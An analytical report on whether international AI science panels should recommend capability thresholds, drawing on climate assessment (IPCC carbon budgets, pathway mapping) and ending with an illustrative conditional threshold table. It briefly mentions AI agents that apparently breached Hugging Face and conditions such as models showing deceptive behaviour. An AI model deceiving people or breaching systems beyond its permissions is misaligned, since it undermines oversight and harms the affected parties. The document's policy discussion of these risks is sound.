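*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which draws on discussions at a July 2024 workshop, argues that scientific rigour alone is not enough to win governments' acceptance of scientific reports on AI. Policymakers who help to draft a report are more likely to accept its findings, but they also slow the work and may weaken the findings to suit their interests. The danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for instance in estimating how likely a future scenario is, and a capability threshold depends on such estimates.

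Pouget and colleagues wanted reports to address the decisions policymakers face without prescribing solutions, so that scientists would keep their credibility and stay out of international politics. They didn't think one body could be rigorous, fast and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two. The UN would produce broad reports over several years, with governments deeply involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent academics would write a separate report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and policymakers would have only a limited say, such as endorsing the list of questions.

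The UN instead chose a panel of independent experts with no plenary of governments. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might weaken the treatment of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The panel has since given those risks plenty of attention, so that part of the warning looks too pessimistic. The concern about legitimacy still applies, since governments could easily disown a threshold they had never approved.

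The UN's older Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation works in a similar way. Governments provide it with data and review its drafts but do not approve its reports, and the General Assembly strengthens the reports' standing by acknowledging them in resolutions. According to Pouget and colleagues, this arrangement is possible partly because radiation science is relatively stable and because the committee explicitly avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. So the committee has kept its standing partly by not recommending the kind of limit that some people want the AI panel to recommend.

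A panel that avoids recommendations can still draw objections, even from a friendly government. In 2024, Ireland's representative on the expert panel for the interim International AI Safety Report published a dissent saying that the report's general tone seemed "excessively negative". The dissent arose because the report had assessed risks and left out most of AI's benefits.

Governments could give a recommendation more legitimacy by asking for it, as German politicians did on climate, and by stating themselves how much risk they would accept. The United States would probably not join the request, but the panel could at least show that it had not appointed itself to the task.

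### Honest brokers and advocates

Roger Pielke, the critic of the 2 °C target, wrote an influential book in 2007 about the roles scientists can play in policy. In his terms, an advocate tries to narrow the choice to a preferred option, while an honest broker widens the choice, or at least clarifies the options, and leaves the decision to others. A doctor acts as an advocate by telling a patient with a bad knee to have an operation, and as an honest broker by explaining what to expect from surgery, physiotherapy and doing nothing.

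*Controversy matters*, a study of how the public judges scientists who advocate, contrasts Pielke's sharper categories with a continuum devised by the climate scientist Simon Donner. On Donner's continuum, a statement moves towards advocacy as it includes more judgement about what ought to happen. The five-step scale from reporting to recommending works similarly. In Pielke's terms, a panel that sets out what follows from each possible limit is close to an honest broker, and one that recommends a single limit is an advocate, however good its evidence.

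Garrard (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, objects that people who contrast brokers with advocates oversimplify objectivity, portraying brokers as neutral and advocates as deceptive and overlooking a wide range of useful work in between. This is a fair criticism of the flattering label "honest", since a doctor who lists three treatments has still decided to leave out a fourth, and an advocate may be honest about the evidence. Pielke's distinction can still describe how advice affects the range of choices, even if no broker is free of values.

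The distinction between recommending and informing matters more for a panel than for an individual scientist. People who read one scientist's recommendation can look for another scientist who disagrees. If a panel that speaks for the field recommends one threshold, it narrows governments' options even without formal power over them. Governments with a different risk tolerance will find it harder to defend a different threshold, because opponents can accuse them of ignoring the science.

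### Experiments on advocacy and trust

Many scientists fear that the public will stop believing them if they recommend policies. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this by showing more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. One of the researchers described the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

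The researchers varied the post. According to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the publisher's summary of the study, there were six versions:

- a recent scientific finding
- the risks and impacts of climate change
- the pros and cons of several policies
- a general call for action
- support for limiting carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants
- support for building more nuclear power plants

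Participants then rated the credibility of Wilson and of climate scientists in general. Wilson lost credibility only when he supported nuclear power, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reported that the loss was slight. The researchers thought people might have been reacting to that policy rather than to a scientist recommending one.

Only two of the six statements endorsed a specific policy, and one of those two somewhat reduced Wilson's credibility. This makes the finding emphasised in the publisher's summary, that the other five statements did no harm, less reassuring for a panel considering a threshold. Wilson was also a favourable test case. The researchers made him a meteorologist because earlier studies had found that people trust weather forecasters, and participants rated all his statements as more scientific than political. In a commentary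 published with the study, Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to mistake them for "a green light".

A scientific journal fared much worse when it endorsed a presidential candidate. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an online experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 election, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 participants who preferred Biden or Donald Trump. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary.

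| Belief | Change among Trump supporters | Change among Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not statistically significant) |

These changes doubled the gap between the two groups in whether they thought *Nature* unbiased, and made the gap in whether they thought it well informed about 3.5 times as large. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the one from *Nature*. Among those who had read about the endorsement, the figure was 14 percentage points lower. The endorsement also did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

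However, the endorsement made no significant difference to whether participants believed a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change that the survey attributed to *Nature*. People may trust a source less and still accept a finding they have heard elsewhere.

Party politics probably explains much of the contrast between the two experiments. A capability threshold is a policy, so recommending one resembles Wilson's posts more than an election endorsement. But Americans might see a UN threshold as partisan if their president had already attacked the UN for trying to regulate AI. Kotcher's experiment also leaves open how people react to institutions. Eos noted that participants might have responded differently if a professional society had made the recommendation.

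Outside the United States, there is survey evidence but less experimental evidence. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. Only 23% of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, close to the 19% who disagreed that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians. The public seems to care much less about the difference between advising and informing than the two AI panels do.

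However, people can approve of advocacy in general and still object to a particular proposal. The survey did not name any policies, and about a quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that scientists should be more involved in policymaking and society. While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. If people also doubt that AI experts listen, a panel that chose a risk tolerance for everybody might make that doubt worse.

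None of these studies tested a panel with a mandate from governments. Such a panel mainly needs to convince ministers, diplomats and their advisers, who have national interests to defend and will read more of its work than a single Facebook post. Public opinion still affects what those people can do. Cologna and colleagues warn that even a small distrustful minority may influence how governments use scientific evidence, especially if it includes people in power.

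### AI researchers' views on red lines

Recommending thresholds could also damage panel members' credibility with other scientists. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, a study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear that advocacy will damage public trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt the advocate's objectivity. Members of an AI panel would have reason to fear their colleagues' doubts, because researchers disagree about thresholds even when they agree about the danger.

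For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that contribute to AI research and might eventually design their own successors. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI, but the interviewees were divided on whether to set red lines for it. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" by developers or governments, so it is a capability threshold but not necessarily an absolute ban.

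Supporters and sceptics alike named three difficulties:

- *Specification.* The more exactly a threshold is defined, the less closely it matches the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check but may not show whether an AI system can improve itself. A vaguer limit on self-improvement might cover routine software changes that make programs run faster.
- *Verification and enforcement.* One company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to prove they were following the rules, and some participants thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems increasingly for their own use, where outsiders might not notice that one had crossed a threshold.
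- *Timing and competition.* A threshold that came too early could hold back useful work, and one that came too late would be useless. One participant thought that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

The sample is too small and selective to show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI model helped sort participants' positions. The interviews took place nearly a year before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds. But the study shows that people can be very worried about a capability and still oppose a threshold for it.

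If a panel recommended a threshold for automated AI research, some of these researchers would therefore question its judgement even though they shared its concern. Its members could reasonably reply that only specification, of the three difficulties, is mainly scientific, and that the developers' own thresholds have the same problem. Verification and enforcement are mostly matters for governments. But a panel that recommended a limit nobody could enforce would probably still get some of the blame.

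Almost all the interviewees supported making AI development more transparent. The most common suggestions included mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more information about the models they use internally. Recommending mandatory reports would be just as prescriptive as recommending a threshold, but panel members would probably lose less respect among their colleagues. Similarly, the fictional Dr Wilson lost credibility over nuclear power but not over limits on coal emissions. In both cases, the loss of respect or credibility seems to depend more on how controversial the recommendation is than on the fact that a scientist makes it.

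The risk to their credibility gives panels an incentive to recommend only what is already popular. Such recommendations would add little, since governments least need outside advice on measures that hardly anyone opposes. Even if popular recommendations don't damage credibility, we can infer little from that about contested ones, and a threshold that restricted a profitable product would be contested.

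### Neutral wording and hidden advice

Scientists can also promote a policy without appearing to recommend it, which Pielke calls stealth advocacy. Havstad and Brown made a similar point when they called the IPCC's claim to neutrality misleading. The UN panel's statement that "legal incentives are needed" is worded as a finding but is a call for governments to act. An open recommendation would at least let readers see that somebody had made a choice, and let them dispute it.

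A panel that promises not to recommend anything and then does so may lose more trust than one whose mandate openly allows recommendations. Zhang's experiment offers some indirect support for this. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had fully expected one. However, officials reading a panel's report may not react like voters reading about a journal.

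The way scientists present their advice also seems to affect trust. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Bienzeisler and Post compared two styles of policy advice. The "epistocrat" claims that science proves a policy right, which leaves no room for debate about values. The "honest broker" separates scientific claims from political ones and admits that one discipline covers only part of the problem. The honest broker style reduced political polarisation in trust, mainly by raising trust among the people whose politics the advice challenged most.

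Unlike Pielke's honest broker, theirs still puts forward a policy option. A panel might therefore recommend a threshold and keep much of its credibility, provided it stated the risk tolerance behind the number and did not claim that the evidence required that number. The problem of legitimacy would remain, because a minister could believe every finding, understand every assumption and still insist that governments should choose the risk tolerance.

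Panel members who want to go further than the panel can speak for themselves, as Bengio and Ressa already do. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* suggests that scientists who take part in activism should present themselves as private citizens, not experts. In that research, activism made scientists seem moderately less competent and more hypocritical, and slightly reduced trust in them.

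## How conditional pathway mapping works in climate assessment

Panel members who don't want to recommend a limit can still set out what would follow from each possible limit. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) describes this method in detail and calls it the "pragmatic-enlightened model". It compares researchers to mapmakers, who show routes to several destinations and what lies along each, and politicians to navigators, who decide where to go.

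### The two models of advice it rejects

Edenhofer and Kowarsch developed their method because they thought the two most common models of scientific advice were flawed. In *Cartography of policy paths* (2015), a longer version of the article, they take their descriptions of both models from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

In the technocratic model, experts choose the goal as well as the means, and politicians turn the result into law. Economists might calculate that 1.5 °C is the best limit and propose measures for reaching it, including nuclear power and a great deal of bioenergy. The main objection is that experts who do this present disputed political views as a scientific consensus. Other experts soon contradict them, so the advice may not even be effective.

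In the decisionist model, politicians set the goal and researchers report the facts about how to reach it. Many people probably have something like this in mind when they call a panel policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Bengio's remark that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences also fits this model well. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that researchers can't report facts free of values even when someone else has chosen the goal. They point to words such as "risk", "vulnerability" and "efficiency", which both describe and evaluate. An economist who calls a carbon tax efficient, for example, has usually added up gains and losses in money without asking who loses.

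The decisionist model also gives researchers no role in examining the goal. If ministers have settled on 2 °C and researchers find that the cheapest way to reach it would make food unaffordable for poor families, the ministers need to know this before they commit. A researcher who only looks for means to a fixed goal might leave the food problem to the agriculture ministry.

### Dewey on ends and means

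The alternative comes from the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, who thought people should judge ideas, including goals as well as scientific hypotheses, by their practical consequences. In his account of inquiry, people notice that something is wrong, analyse the problem and decide what they want instead. They then think of ways to get it and consider what each would lead to. After acting, they compare the results with what they expected. They may find that they should change the goal either when they consider the likely consequences or when they compare the results.

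Someone who wants to live by the sea, for instance, may find that every house they can afford there is three hours from work. They could look for a cheaper mortgage, but they might sensibly decide they don't want to live by the sea after all. They couldn't have reached that decision by thinking about the sea alone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, whom Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote, wrote that changing one's values is frequently "the only way of solving a problem".

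Their example starts with a government that wants to keep warming below 2 °C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and energy companies respond by burning large quantities of crops. At first this seems to work, and the air gets cleaner because people burn less coal and oil. But farmers clear land to grow the crops, which releases carbon dioxide, and food prices may rise. The government now has to add food security to its goals and decide how much it matters. It might choose other means or reconsider the 2 °C limit.

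A government could use this reasoning as an excuse to abandon any goal that proves expensive. But the same reasoning can also favour a stricter goal, if cutting emissions brings cleaner air or more secure energy supplies that nobody had counted. Dewey's account doesn't settle how to weigh food against warming, which Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave to fair democratic procedures.

### The procedure

As a way of running an assessment, the method has five steps:

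1. *Identify the disputed goals.* Researchers do this together with people whom the problem affects, since researchers alone are likely to overlook some goals. If people disagree about what the problem is, the assessment covers more than one version of it.
2. *Build several pathways to each goal.* A pathway combines a goal with the policies for reaching it.
3. *Report the consequences.* Researchers estimate costs, risks, side effects and benefits for other goals, and state the uncertainties and disputed assumptions.
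4. *Let readers revise their goals.* The public debates the pathways and governments choose, often something slightly different from any pathway in the report. This step happens outside the assessment.
5. *Examine what happened and repeat.* Researchers study the policies' actual effects and use them in the next assessment.

Such an assessment requires agreement that the statements about each pathway are consistent and scientifically sound, but not agreement on which pathway is best. This would suit a panel like the UN's, whose 40 members could agree on what a strict limit would cost without agreeing to support it.

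Edenhofer and Kowarsch give three reasons for presenting several pathways even if one of them might be best. First, nobody can identify the best one before comparing it with others, and uncertainty usually makes it impossible even then. Second, politicians find it harder to claim that science leaves them no alternative when the report presents several. Third, people with opposing values sometimes discover that they support the same policy for different reasons.

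The drawback of mapping pathways is the amount of work it takes. Researchers have published little on what existing climate policies have achieved. Comparing the damage from warming with the cost of preventing it is also inconvenient, because the IPCC covers the first in Working Group II's report and the second in Working Group III's. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think a full map would require merging the groups.

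### Carbon budgets as conditional statements

The IPCC already uses parts of the method. In its 2014 report, Edenhofer's Working Group III compared several levels of ambition without recommending one. The simplest example, though, comes from Working Group I, which covers the physical science. A remaining carbon budget is the most carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit with a given probability. Scientists can calculate it because warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions, by about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2021 gives these budgets, in billions of tonnes from the start of 2020:

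| Limit on warming | 17% chance of staying below it | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7 °C | 1,450 | 1,050 | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2 °C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

A reader, such as a government, makes two value judgements, choosing a temperature limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and then finds the carbon budget that follows. The budget is 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, but only 300 billion for a chance of about five in six.

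900 billion appears twice in the table because the same emissions would give a 17% chance of staying below 1.5 °C and an 83% chance of staying below 2 °C. A minister could accurately present one plan as a probable success or a probable failure by choosing which limit to mention. Because the whole table is published, opponents can easily point this out.

Governments approved the table as part of the summary, the most prominent place for a finding according to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists. The governments would probably have argued much longer over a single budget.

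The percentages mainly reflect uncertainty about how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide. They don't include uncertainty about what temperatures will do after emissions reach net zero, which could change a budget by 420 billion tonnes in either direction. That is more than the whole budget for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Larger or smaller cuts in other gases, such as methane, could shift each budget by another 220 billion tonnes or more. The IPCC explains this beside or below the table, but a government that chooses the 67% column could still end up with odds quite different from 67%.

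Conditional statements also go out of date. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so since 2020 it has used more than half of the 500-billion-tonne budget and most of the 300-billion-tonne budget.

### Four ways to reach 1.5 °C

A carbon budget doesn't show how to stay within it, so the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C described four illustrative pathways. They differ greatly in how much energy people use and how much carbon dioxide they later remove from the air. Three of the four use bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) for removal. Farmers grow crops that absorb carbon dioxide, power plants burn the crops, and operators capture the gas and store it underground.

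| Pathway | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | Energy demand in 2050, compared with 2010 | Captured through BECCS by 2100 (billion tonnes) | Land for energy crops in 2050 (million km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, low energy demand | −58% | −32% | 0 | 0.2 |
| P2, broad focus on sustainability | −47% | +2% | 151 | 0.9 |
| P3, middle of the road | −41% | +21% | 414 | 2.8 |
| P4, high energy demand | +4% | +44% | 1,191 | 7.2 |

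The table shows what each pathway requires. Somebody who dislikes BECCS can choose P1, but then the world has to use a third less energy. P4 postpones the difficult cuts but needs energy crops covering an area nearly the size of Australia. A reader who finds all four pathways unacceptable has a reason to reconsider the 1.5 °C limit, which is the kind of revision Dewey had in mind.

The pathways have different consequences even if all of them end the century at about 1.5 °C. In P4, temperatures rise well past the limit, then fall as BECCS removes carbon dioxide. According to the IPCC, sea level would take centuries to millennia to reverse course, even with large removals.

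### How carbon removal entered the pathways

When the IPCC published these pathways, nobody had used BECCS at anything like the scale P3 and P4 require. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how this speculative technology became so prominent.

In 2006 the IPCC decided that outside modellers should write its next set of scenarios, so that it would assess knowledge without also producing it. Experts met in September 2007 to discuss which pathways to include. They defined each one by its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. They disagreed over whether the lowest should be 2.9 or 2.6.

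Only one modelling group had produced a pathway to 2.6, so it hardly represented the research, and even its creators doubted that it was technically feasible. But Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would be "policy prescriptive", because governments would then have no assessment of that future and might never consider it. The IPCC agreed that it had to consider the pathway. A special committee checked the logic and calculations, and modellers produced four replications, all of which relied on BECCS. The committee acknowledged that some assumptions about technology and institutions would be "very challenging to achieve", but it recommended the pathway.

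Meinshausen and Hare had a good point, since governments are unlikely to discuss a pathway that authors leave out. But including it also had political consequences. Beck and Mahony argue that when the IPCC adopts a speculative pathway, that pathway becomes a politically powerful vision of what the world can do. The committee could check that the calculations were sound, but not that anyone would build the plants.

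The economic models behind the pathways also tend to favour late removal, because they minimise the total cost of reaching a goal and usually count future costs at less than their full value. Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs $50 today, while removing a tonne in 60 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the future $200 counts as about $11, so later removal is the cheaper option in the model. At 1%, it counts as about $110, and cutting emissions now is cheaper. The choice of rate is partly a judgement about how much future people's costs matter, but readers who see only the finished pathway may think that BECCS was selected for engineering reasons. Edenhofer and Kowarsch give the use of a single discount rate as an example of researchers treating a value as fixed.

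Critics fear that governments will put off expensive cuts because they count on removals that may never happen. This is hard to prove, since governments were putting off cuts long before modellers took up BECCS. It is easier to see how "the world can stay below 2 °C if it removes carbon dioxide on a vast scale" soon loses its condition and becomes "the world can stay below 2 °C". The IPCC does warn, but only in a footnote, that it is neutral about the social and economic assumptions behind its scenarios and that the scenarios "do not cover all possible scenarios".

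### Choices that authors can't hand over

The philosophers Havstad and Brown, who also criticised the IPCC's claim to neutrality, make a more general objection in *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*. As the thesis *Climate science advice and values* (2024) explains, the mapping method accepts that scientists' errors have moral consequences, but tries to escape the problem by leaving the final choice of policy to politicians. Havstad and Brown reply that authors make many value-laden choices while drawing the map, and can't defer all of them to its users.

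Carbon pathways depend on many choices that involve values. Someone has to choose a discount rate, estimate how much energy crops will yield on poor soil, and decide how many replications make a pathway credible. Authors can't practically show the results for every combination of options, because a pathway that depended on only ten choices with two options each would need 1,024 versions, too many for a minister to read. They therefore have to decide which choices to show, and that decision also involves values.

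*Making Uncertainties Explicit* describes when scientists can leave value judgements to decision-makers by reporting their uncertainty. The scientists' choice of methods must add little further uncertainty, and neither they nor the decision-makers can be likely to manipulate or misunderstand the result. The chapter concludes that climate science meets these conditions poorly. Carbon budgets probably come closer than economic pathways do, because budgets depend mostly on physics, while pathways also depend on guesses about technology and behaviour a lifetime from now.

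Even the standard of evidence for including a finding can favour some readers over others. Elabbar argues this on grounds of justice, using the IPCC's assessment of climate impacts. If researchers have studied some regions much less than others, a uniformly high standard leaves the less-studied regions with fewer findings. Policymakers there may find nothing relevant to their region and easily mistake that gap for an absence of danger.

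Other critics think that scientists should do more than map pathways. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects to the defence that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their claims. He thinks such hedging can violate a "no-passing-the-buck principle", under which scientists sometimes owe the public their judgement. A patient whose doctor lists four treatments with their side effects may reasonably ask which one the doctor would choose. But a doctor usually knows what the patient wants, whereas a panel that advises nearly 200 governments would have to choose whose wishes to follow.

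### The defenders' replies

Edenhofer answered some of these worries before the critics published them. He and Jan Minx, who headed Working Group III's technical support unit, wrote "Mapmakers and navigators" for *Science* in 2014, after governments had cut material from the group's summary in Berlin. According to the Potsdam Institute's press release *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, they wanted clearly distinct roles, with scientists developing pathways to alternative climate goals and policymakers deciding which to take. They also recognised that facts and values are entangled, so they did not promise that the pathways would be value-free.

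Havstad and Brown's objection refutes the claim that mapping is neutral, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch claim only that it is less prescriptive than the alternatives. A single recommended limit would depend on the same hidden choices about discount rates and crop yields, and its authors would also have to choose a goal. The objection therefore counts at least as heavily against recommending a limit as against mapping.

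Edenhofer and Kowarsch also expected the complaint about missing pathways. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and other affected people in selecting the pathways, and choosing ones that reflect opposing political views. This would probably have brought the dispute over BECCS into the open sooner, but it would do less about small technical choices that no outsider knows to ask about. They also admit that researchers still know too little about how to involve so many people in a global assessment. This is a serious gap because much of their defence depends on that involvement.

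Politicians may ignore the conditions attached to a pathway. Edenhofer's answer, in the newsletter of the German research centre UFZ (2014), was that scientists must learn to draw maps of policy options and politicians must learn to read them. This divides the blame fairly, but politicians who benefit from ignoring the conditions have little reason to learn.

Finally, the defenders expect the maps to improve. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think even rough estimates can help, as early maps of Africa did, if researchers keep correcting them. The pathways to 1.5 °C offer some support. Only a few months after Beck and Mahony published their criticism, the IPCC included P1, which uses no BECCS. But this was eleven years after the experts argued over 2.6, and governments had adopted the Paris Agreement in the meantime.

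Corrections will be slower still if governments resist the fifth step, the study of what their policies achieved. Edenhofer said after the Berlin session that he would have liked more agreement on material evaluating past climate policies, and he and Kowarsch report that some governments strongly oppose such evaluations. Without them, researchers can still revise a pathway whenever a better economic model appears, but they learn much less about whether the policies in the previous map worked.

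## A conditional threshold table for AI, worked through

Neither AI panel has published an equivalent of the IPCC's carbon budget table, which lets a government look up a limit once it has chosen a goal and a risk tolerance. But parts of such a table already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes scenarios for how fast capabilities might grow, and policy researchers have designed commitments that tie a capability to a safeguard.

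### The OECD's scenarios to 2030

Bengio and colleagues took their scenarios from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four courses that AI progress might take and gives an indicative time horizon for each. The figures below are for software tasks that a model completes half the time.

| Scenario | Assumption | Horizon in mid-2030 |
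|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon doubles once more and stops | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | The horizon doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The 24 days appear to be 24-hour days, which makes about 576 hours of work, or 14 working weeks. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios because they think the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios, with low confidence. Bengio was one of the nine people Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, so his report's use of the scenarios is not an independent endorsement.

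Some of the numbers are little more than placeholders. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that the fourth scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, but in 2034 if it came 3% faster. They also stop extrapolating at a time horizon of one month because they assume it is no longer a useful indicator of capability beyond that point.

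The scenarios use information up to October 2025, and one figure is already out of date. By March 2026 the best model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, four times what the first scenario allows for mid-2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than in that scenario.

A conditional table needs to show a minister both what AI systems might do and which level of ability calls for safeguards. The scenarios cover only the first, up to 2030.

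### If-then commitments

If-then commitments require a stated safeguard once a model has a stated capability. Most developers' safety frameworks rely on them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through one in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

He calls the capability a tripwire. His example involves a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't do both should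 not release the model or even keep it.

The newsletter Transformer noted that such commitments strongly resemble the "blueprint" for AI policy that Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for, which would map conditions, such as particular capabilities, to "candidate policy responses". A list of candidates suits an assessment panel better than a commitment does, because somebody else still has to choose among them.

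Karnofsky's example doesn't show how to choose the tripwire. He assumes for the sake of argument that some version of the commitment has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and he doesn't derive the 10% from a risk tolerance. A government therefore can't tell whether 5% or 20% would suit it better. A conditional table has to show how the threshold follows from a risk tolerance.

### An illustrative table

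The table below is an illustration, not an estimate of real risks. Its limits of 32 and 320 hours come from the invented example of two governments that disagree about the value of a life. Its restriction, which halves the risk of an attack that would kill a million people, comes from the same example.

The dates count from the middle of March 2026, with a horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, models reach a limit of *H* hours after

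*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H* / 16) days.

The lower limit is one doubling away, and the higher limit is about 4.3 doublings away. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 131 days since 2023. A doubling time of 207 days is close to the seven-month average since 2019.

| Limit | Date if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 207 days | Safeguards that would halve the risk | Cost | Who bears it |
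|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours (a life valued at $10 million) | June 2026, after 89 days | July 2026, after 131 days | October 2026, after 207 days | Vetted users, monitoring, and protection of the model against theft | $10 billion a year | Developers, and customers who lose access |
| 320 hours (a life valued at $1 million) | April 2027, after 385 days | October 2027, after 566 days | August 2028, after 895 days | The same | The same, but starting 10 to 23 months later | The same groups once the restriction starts; until then the public, at a risk that rises to 2% a year |

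The safeguards resemble those in Karnofsky's example, and the cost is invented. A real table would need cost figures from developers, who have a reason to exaggerate them.

The burden would also fall more heavily on developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove most of a model's safeguards, so these developers couldn't comply with either row and would have to stop releasing such models. The Carnegie Endowment primer leaves open whether they should have to, because some risks may justify restricting a company's own service but not giving up the benefits of open models. A fuller table might therefore have a separate row for open models.

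### What a government could learn from it

A government that values a life at $10 million would have little or no time left. At either of the faster rates, models passed its limit during the summer of 2026, and at the slowest rate they would pass it in the second week of October. A government that values a life at $1 million would have between six months and almost two years left.

One government values a life ten times as highly as the other, but they differ by only 10 to 23 months on when to act, because a quantity that keeps doubling grows tenfold in just over three doublings. Diplomats might find it easier to negotiate over months than over the value of a life.

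The panel could also work out what the earlier start would achieve. Imposing the restriction at 32 hours instead of 320 would cost an extra $8 billion to $19 billion, depending on how fast the horizon grows. If the probability of an attack rises with the horizon as in the invented example, the earlier start would prevent between 3,200 and 7,400 deaths on average, even though there would very likely be no attack in that period. At all three growth rates, this comes to about $2.6 million for each death prevented. The panel could publish that figure without siding with either the government that would consider it cheap or the one that would consider it too expensive.

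The cost per death prevented is the same at every rate of progress because faster progress shortens the extra period of restriction and reduces the deaths prevented in the same proportion. Governments that agreed on the risk could therefore choose between the two limits without agreeing on a forecast of progress. They would need a forecast only to know how soon to prepare.

### Reports that come too late

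The UN's AI panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. If the horizon was doubling every 89 days, models had passed 32 hours almost three weeks earlier. The panel's next annual report is meant to inform a dialogue in May 2027, and at the same rate models would pass 320 hours the month before. A panel that only reported which limits models had already passed could miss both crossings by a few weeks and announce them up to a year late.

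Publishing dates in advance would help, and so would a buffer. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests requiring safeguards when tests show a model is near a tripwire, before the model has clearly reached it. The size of the buffer should depend on how long a government needs to act. Suppose it takes six months to bring a rule into force. At the fastest rate, the horizon quadruples in that time, so work on the 320-hour limit would have to start when models reached about 77 hours. At the slowest rate, it could wait until they reached about 170 hours.

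Once models have passed a limit, a government may be tempted to decide that it never meant to choose it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people act as if they had written down their conditions a few years ago. It lists conditions that someone might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as signs of deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them. People who already want a pause can easily choose such conditions in hindsight. But the post identifies a weakness in tables without commitments, since a government can move to a more lenient row each time models reach its limit.

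### Changing the starting point

The starting horizon of 16 hours is uncertain, and the dates change considerably with it. In the middle column, which assumes a doubling every 131 days, models reach 320 hours in October 2027. If the true horizon in March 2026 was only 8.5 hours, they would reach that level at the end of January 2028, and if it was 55 hours, in February 2027.

For the lower limit, the error determines whether the government is late at all. Models starting from 8.5 hours would not reach 32 hours until November 2026, but if they started from 55 hours, they had already passed that level before the count began.

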